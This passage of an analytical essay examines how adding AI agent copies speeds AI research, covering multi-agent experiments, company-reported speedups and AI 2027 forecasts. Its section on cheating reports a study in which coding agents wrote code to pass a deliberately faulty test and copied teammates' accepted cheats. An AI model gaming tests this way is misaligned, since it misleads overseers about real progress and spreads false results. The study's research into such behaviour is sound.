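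The likely reason is that the agents copied each other. In one run, six of an agent's eight teammates resubmitted its new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas through a small team, but it can make a large team settle on one approach too early. The forum's index also didn't list every post in the biggest teams, which may have hurt their performance. Each of the larger team sizes was tested in only one to five runs.

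On three tasks, teams with one agent as manager scored lower than agents that didn't communicate, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. This is a problem for Dwarkesh Patel's idea of a central AI that directs every copy. But a manager helped most in Kim and colleagues' financial tasks, where the subtasks were clear from the start. A central AI may be better at assigning known tasks than at leading a search for new ideas.

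Extra agents also add costs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. This result measures token use rather than speed, and a company in a hurry might pay more per agent to finish sooner.

### A compiler built by 16 agents

A project can be easy to divide among agents at one stage and almost impossible to divide at the next. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000.

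The agents had no manager, so each claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name. If two agents chose the same task, the second had to pick another. At first, hundreds of tests were failing, so each agent could fix a different one. Later, each worked on getting a different small program to compile.

The agents then got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was effectively one enormous test, so every agent found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Running 16 agents was therefore no more useful than running one.

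Carlini divided the work again using GCC, an existing compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve the files in that selection. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files, and eventually Claude's compiler could compile the whole kernel.

Carlini didn't time one agent on the same job, so λ can't be calculated from the project. But the project suggests that λ fell from near 1 to near 0 and then rose again, with the same agents throughout. The GCC test is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology. AI researchers usually have no finished version of what they are building, so they can't always divide their work this way.

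Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game in 12 hours. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes accepted into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while doing a lot of work on shared files. All the games were bad, even when most changes were accepted.

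### More agents on machine learning research

No published study seems to have run the experiment Trammell proposed, in which larger and larger groups of agents try to make NanoGPT train faster in a fixed time. The closest is by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose agents spent up to 72 hours on each of 30 machine learning competitions. Each agent had its own chip and could build on the others' solutions. The table shows their average rank, again with 100 as the top.

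| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents got as far in 3 hours as one agent did in 24, so they were eight times as fast, which gives a λ of 1.5. Eight agents were barely better than four. Each average has a standard error of three or four points, so these exponents are rough.

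Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted their results with a formula in which returns to both time and agents are logarithmic. The formula implies that 240 agents would need about 3 hours to match what 8 agents do in 24, which gives a λ of 0.62. This is close to the 0.56 implied by AI 2027, but 240 agents is far beyond the range of the data. The estimate also assumes that the company buys a new chip for every agent. With a fixed supply of chips, the gain would be smaller.

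The λ of 1.5 for the first four agents is surprising, because an exponent above 1 means that extra copies help more than extra speed. Wang and colleagues found something similar on the network classification task. Doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while using those 6 extra hours for a second agent raised the score by 5.4 points. An agent that worked twice as fast would presumably gain about as little as one with twice the time. AI 2027 instead assumes that speed is worth much more than copies.

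This is probably because today's agents get stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents thought less and made smaller edits as a session went on, until a lone agent was changing only a few lines at a time. In one test, another 30 attempts improved a stuck agent's best score by 1.6%. When the agent forgot everything except its best solution, the same number of attempts improved the score by 4.5%. A superhuman researcher that didn't get stuck would gain more from speed, and extra copies would help it less by comparison.

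Two studies used nanochat, a small language model that agents try to improve in five-minute training runs. Tan and colleagues compared one agent with four independent agents that split the same total budget. The four did 10 to 21% better on three other tasks but no better on nanochat. Four agents that shared solutions and periodically forgot the rest reduced nanochat's error measure from 0.980 to 0.961.

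In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents divided themselves into three teams, which worked on nanochat's architecture, training schedule and optimizer. They found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. Both studies suggest that organization matters even when experiments or money are limited. Neither varied group size enough to estimate λ.

AI 2027 assumes that extra thinking can save experiment compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tested this by making Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model got 1.38 times as much out of its experiment compute, at a 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. A single copy also did all the thinking, and dividing it among several copies might have been less useful.

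### Copies that make the same choices

Kokotajlo and Lifland could only guess how much the similarity between copies would slow research. Anthropic has since seen several cases of such similarity. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents free to build anything impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

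The same happens in AI research. In *Athanor* (2026), agents trying to improve a model through further training converged on a single collection of training data. *Athanor* compares this to an "idea basin", a small set of ideas that an agent keeps returning to, except that here a whole team shared it.

Similar agents can also waste a shared resource. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents all flooded it with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. If a company's agents all competed for experiment compute this way, the company would have to ration it.

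Some of these problems have simple remedies. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), agents had to claim numbered folders so that no two would try the same approach. *AReaL-RSI* gave agents different roles, and in its tests this reduced the running time of the programs they wrote by 1 to 34% compared with sharing experience alone. But copies with different assignments still have the same judgment, so if all of them wrongly think an idea is hopeless, none may test it properly even when told to.

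Groups can also fail to use knowledge that only one member has. Anthropic gave each of four agents some of the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they shared favored the wrong option, while those known to only one agent showed which was right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

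### Cheating spreads between agents

Sharing work can spread bad methods as well as good ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer. A correct program would fail that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report it. Some agents instead broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer.

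When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped, but did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents lowered the cheating rate after several rounds from 30% to 12%. However, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, and no agent cheated on the networks' second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

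For an AI company, this is a drawback of close coordination. If one agent finds a way to make a method look better than it is, thousands of others might build on the false result or use the same trick. The company would seem to be making faster progress than it was, and any λ calculated from accepted work would be too high. Keeping teams separate would limit the damage but also slow the spread of good ideas.

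### How much applies to superhuman researchers

The coordination failures are probably the least reliable evidence of how AI 2027's AI researchers would perform. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, agents became much better at combining their code, and Mythos 5 was far better than earlier models at using facts that only one agent knew. An AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher should also be able to tell when another agent has already fixed a bug.

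Better models might also gain less from extra copies because they would get stuck less often and their attempts might vary less. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. But that threshold applies to tasks with a fixed list of right answers, and research always has harder problems to move on to.

The limits that come from the work itself are more likely to remain. A smarter agent still has to wait for one experiment to finish before designing another that depends on it, and still needs a reliable way to tell whether a result is real. The compiler project showed that a good test can sometimes make a task much easier to divide. Superhuman researchers might be very good at inventing such tests, which is a reason to expect a higher λ for them than for today's agents.

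These experiments differ most from AI 2027's scenario in group size. Most start with one agent and add between 3 and 99 more, whereas AI 2027's company goes from about 1,700 researchers to 50,000. A lone agent has plenty of obvious work to hand to a second, so even a λ of 1.5 for the first four agents is compatible with a very low λ for the last 48,000.

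## Measured speedups inside AI companies

AI companies have given agents a growing share of their own research since 2025 and published figures on how much this helps. The figures range from a 1.25-fold to a 12-fold speedup, partly because they measure different things.

Code output is the amount of code that people and their agents finish. Researcher productivity is how much useful work each researcher does, including work other than coding. Effective labor is the company's total research effort after the parallelization penalty, so it also grows when the company hires. The pace of research depends on chips as well as effective labor, and the AI R&D progress multiplier describes how much AI alone changes that pace.

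Suppose AI makes each researcher 2.8 times as productive while the staff doubles. At a λ of 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies effective labor by 1.4, so the two changes together multiply it by about 4. With the same chips, research might go about twice as fast.

### From 8 times the code to 2.8 times the productivity

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code meant for its researchers. The increase compares the average contributor's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with that of 2021 to 2024. Kwa started with a standard production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output:

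Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's work, C is code, O is everything else the researcher produces, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa set β at one half, the median guess of the people he asked, and assumed that AI helped only with coding. Eight times the code then gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

times the output. This is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.8 times as fast. To get the same benefit by hiring, Anthropic would need about 8 times as many researchers at a λ of 0.5, or 6 times as many at the λ of 0.56 that AI 2027's numbers imply. (The 8 here matches the increase in code only because β and λ are both one half.)

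The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and a researcher's other work. This σ is separate from the one between labor and chips. To see how much it mattered, Kwa used the more general formula that keeps σ constant at any chosen value. If each hour of coding becomes g times as productive and researchers divide their time as well as possible, productivity rises by a factor of

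U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

and code output rises by a factor of

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

Anthropic published M but not g. With M at 8, each value of σ leaves only one possible pair of g and U.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
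| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Productivity barely changes with σ because two effects nearly cancel. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they must code far more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. When σ is high, they spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold increase comes from the extra hours spent coding and the speedup per hour is smaller.

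The cancellation is a coincidence, and it is most exact when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If output had risen 20-fold, the same formulas would give a productivity gain of 3.4x at a σ of 0.5 and 6x at a σ of 2. The estimate also depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. The gain is 1.9x if that share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%.

Kwa's calculation is also some evidence against a strict form of the Amdahl's law objection. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, which had not sped up, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, though some of that code may not have been worth writing.

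### Is the extra code worth as much?

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, where mistakes do more harm. Kwa allowed for this by giving important code a third of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which lowered the productivity gain to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten open-source developers added roughly 1.8 times as much code when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is about 2x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, before code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times.

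Some of the code may also have little value. People at METR now produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. They may also write more code than is useful because writing it has become fun. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thought that after both corrections, Anthropic's useful code might have risen only about 2.5-fold. That is a productivity gain of 1.6x by Kwa's first formula.

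Kwa's own central estimate is a speedup of 2.5x from coding agents alone. Help with other work would raise it. For example, if AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, a speedup of 2.8x would become 3.2x.

None of these figures is a research speedup, because more productive researchers still share the same chips. Kwa converted them with Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, in which the pace of research is proportional to serial labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, a productivity gain of 2.83x makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes a gain of 3.5x. The labor exponent is almost the same as the 0.57 that AI 2027's numbers imply for speed, so this conversion tests neither forecast.

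The formula also shows that growth in computing power could easily be mistaken for a benefit of AI. If a company's compute grew eightfold over two years while its researchers became 3.5 times as productive, it would make progress about five times as fast, but its AI R&D progress multiplier would be only 2.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published both staff members' estimates of their own productivity and the company's estimates of the overall speedup.

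| Date | Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.25x | Productivity | Median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of its coding agent |
| Spring 2026 | 4x | Productivity | Staff survey |
| April 2026 | "Well short of" 2x | Overall pace | System card for Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | "Not yet" 2x | Research speed | Risk report |
| September 2026 | At least 1.5x | Overall speedup | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 |
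| Autumn 2026 | About 12x | Productivity | Informal reports from staff |

The difference between the two surveys isn't clear evidence of a trend. The first survey covers a small group of heavy users and reports a median. The AI Futures Project describes the second survey's 4x as a geometric mean, although Kwa calls it a median.

Self-reports have a poor record. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

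Anthropic hasn't explained publicly how it converts productivity gains into an estimate of research speedup. By Greenblatt's formula, a 4x productivity gain would make research 2.1x as fast, yet Anthropic put the speedup well short of 2x that same spring. Either the staff overestimated their productivity, or labor contributes less than the formula assumes. With an exponent of about 0.3 on labor, a 4x gain would make research 1.5x as fast. By August, the company was less sure that the speedup was below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the risk report has a central estimate just under 2x and includes a statement that a higher true figure is plausible.

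OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) notes that this ratio measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, the company would have 4.1 times as much labor in total, and at a λ of 0.5 its effective labor would about double. Nobody has published what an agent's hour is worth. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the software that runs its models.

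Use of the agents has grown far faster than any estimate of the pace of research. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. Steeply diminishing returns to extra agents could explain the gap between agent use and the pace of research, but so could researchers starting to give agents longer and less valuable tasks.

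Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers now refuse to work without AI, even for a study. Those who still take part are probably the ones AI helps least. The use of parallel agents is the hardest part of the speedup to measure, because METR also couldn't reliably measure how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once.

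### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

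The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

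METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached that estimate.

This doubling covers all progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs, so it isn't an AI R&D progress multiplier. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute, as AI 2027 assumes for the industry, and compute kept contributing at the old rate. Software progress would then have been about three times as fast as before. With 80% of the acceleration due to AI, the multiplier would be about 2.1 if the other 20% also came from software, and 2.6 if none of it did. It could be higher, because researchers in 2026 face harder problems than researchers in 2024 did.

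In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates how much labor such a speedup would take. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter about equally, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10x because improvements get harder to find as progress speeds up. This is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally report.

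Cotra stresses that a 10x speedup means researchers do everything ten times as fast, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring more people, no matter how many. At a λ of 0.5, it would take 100 times as many researchers. If Cotra is right, the effect of AI is already closer to making each researcher faster than to adding more researchers, even though researchers get this effect by running several agents in parallel.

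However, Cotra's calculation infers labor from the pace of research by assuming an exponent, so it can't show how much progress a given amount of labor produces. That would require measuring labor and progress independently. If the staff's 12x estimate and a multiplier of 2.1 to 2.6 were both accurate, the exponent for serial labor would be between 0.3 and 0.4, well below the 0.5 that Cotra assumes. If the staff are overestimating, as the developers in METR's experiment did, the exponent is higher.

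In the April system card, Anthropic wrote that the speedup came mostly from engineering and much less from research judgment. At that point, its agents resembled a partial version of AI 2027's superhuman coder rather than a superhuman AI researcher.

### How forecasters changed their minds

When AI 2027 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028. Eli Lifland told AXRP, in an interview released in August 2026, that Kokotajlo had since moved it to 2030. Lifland's median was 2035 for AGI and 2032 for an AI that could replace a company's coders. These forecasts predated Claude Opus 4.6, and Lifland expected to move some of them earlier. His median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, twice as long as in AI 2027, and he gave a 20% chance that it would take ten years or more.

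The AI Futures Project's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It added a method that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2x and guessed that the gain above 1x doubles every five months. The uplift would then be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, and 20x, his threshold for full automation of coding, after about 21.

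The same update made the forecast takeoff after that point somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time needed to train new AIs with the improved methods. But early results on research taste led Lifland to expect AIs to improve at it faster. A third forecaster on the project gave a 25% chance that unknown steps that must happen in order would make the next stage of the takeoff take at least six months.

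METR's assessment came out after that update and surprised several people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in November expected AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Both the reported speedups and progress in mathematics influenced Patel.

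Ege Erdil remains more skeptical. In a debate described by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and, according to Patel, expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, still far sooner than in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu, which has a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than Patel had expected, and both thought even a 20% chance was high enough to require serious planning.

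### From today's speedup to 5x

In AI 2027, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and 5 times as fast in March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives. A steady exponential rise between these points would have reached a little over 3x by October 2026. METR's central estimate implies a multiplier of 2.1 to 2.6, which is somewhat lower. Mowshowitz instead reads METR's finding as several months ahead of AI 2027. The public evidence can't settle whether the speedup is ahead of or behind AI 2027, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress allows a multiplier from about 1.4 to 4.2.

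Even a precise figure for today's speedup would do little to test the 5x estimate. In Kwa's formulas, values of σ that fit the present equally well lead to very different results once coding is 100 times as fast, as AI 2027 assumes for the superhuman coder. The last column of the table uses Greenblatt's exponent for labor.

| σ between coding and other work | Productivity with 8 times the code | Productivity with coding 100 times as fast | Research speed at that point |
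|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75x | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| 1 | 2.83x | 10x | 3.5x |
| 2 | 2.91x | 51x | 8.6x |

Today's researchers already have most of the speedup that faster coding can give them if σ is 0.5, but most of it is still to come if σ is 2. AI 2027's 5x lies between the last two rows, though it comes from an estimate of how much compute researchers could save if coding took little effort.

Agents now wait for people to choose their tasks and review their work, which also limits all the current figures. A company may get little from its hundredth agent per researcher for this reason. Full automation would remove this limit, so in this respect today's gains could understate those from a superhuman AI researcher.

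Today's gains could also overstate what more copies would add. Companies presumably start by giving agents the work that is easiest to divide and check, and additional labor has to share the same chips. The models also improved throughout 2026 while companies ran more of them, so the published figures combine the effects of better agents, faster agents and more agents. To isolate the value of extra copies, a company would have to give similar teams the same model and experiment compute, and vary only how many agents each team could run.
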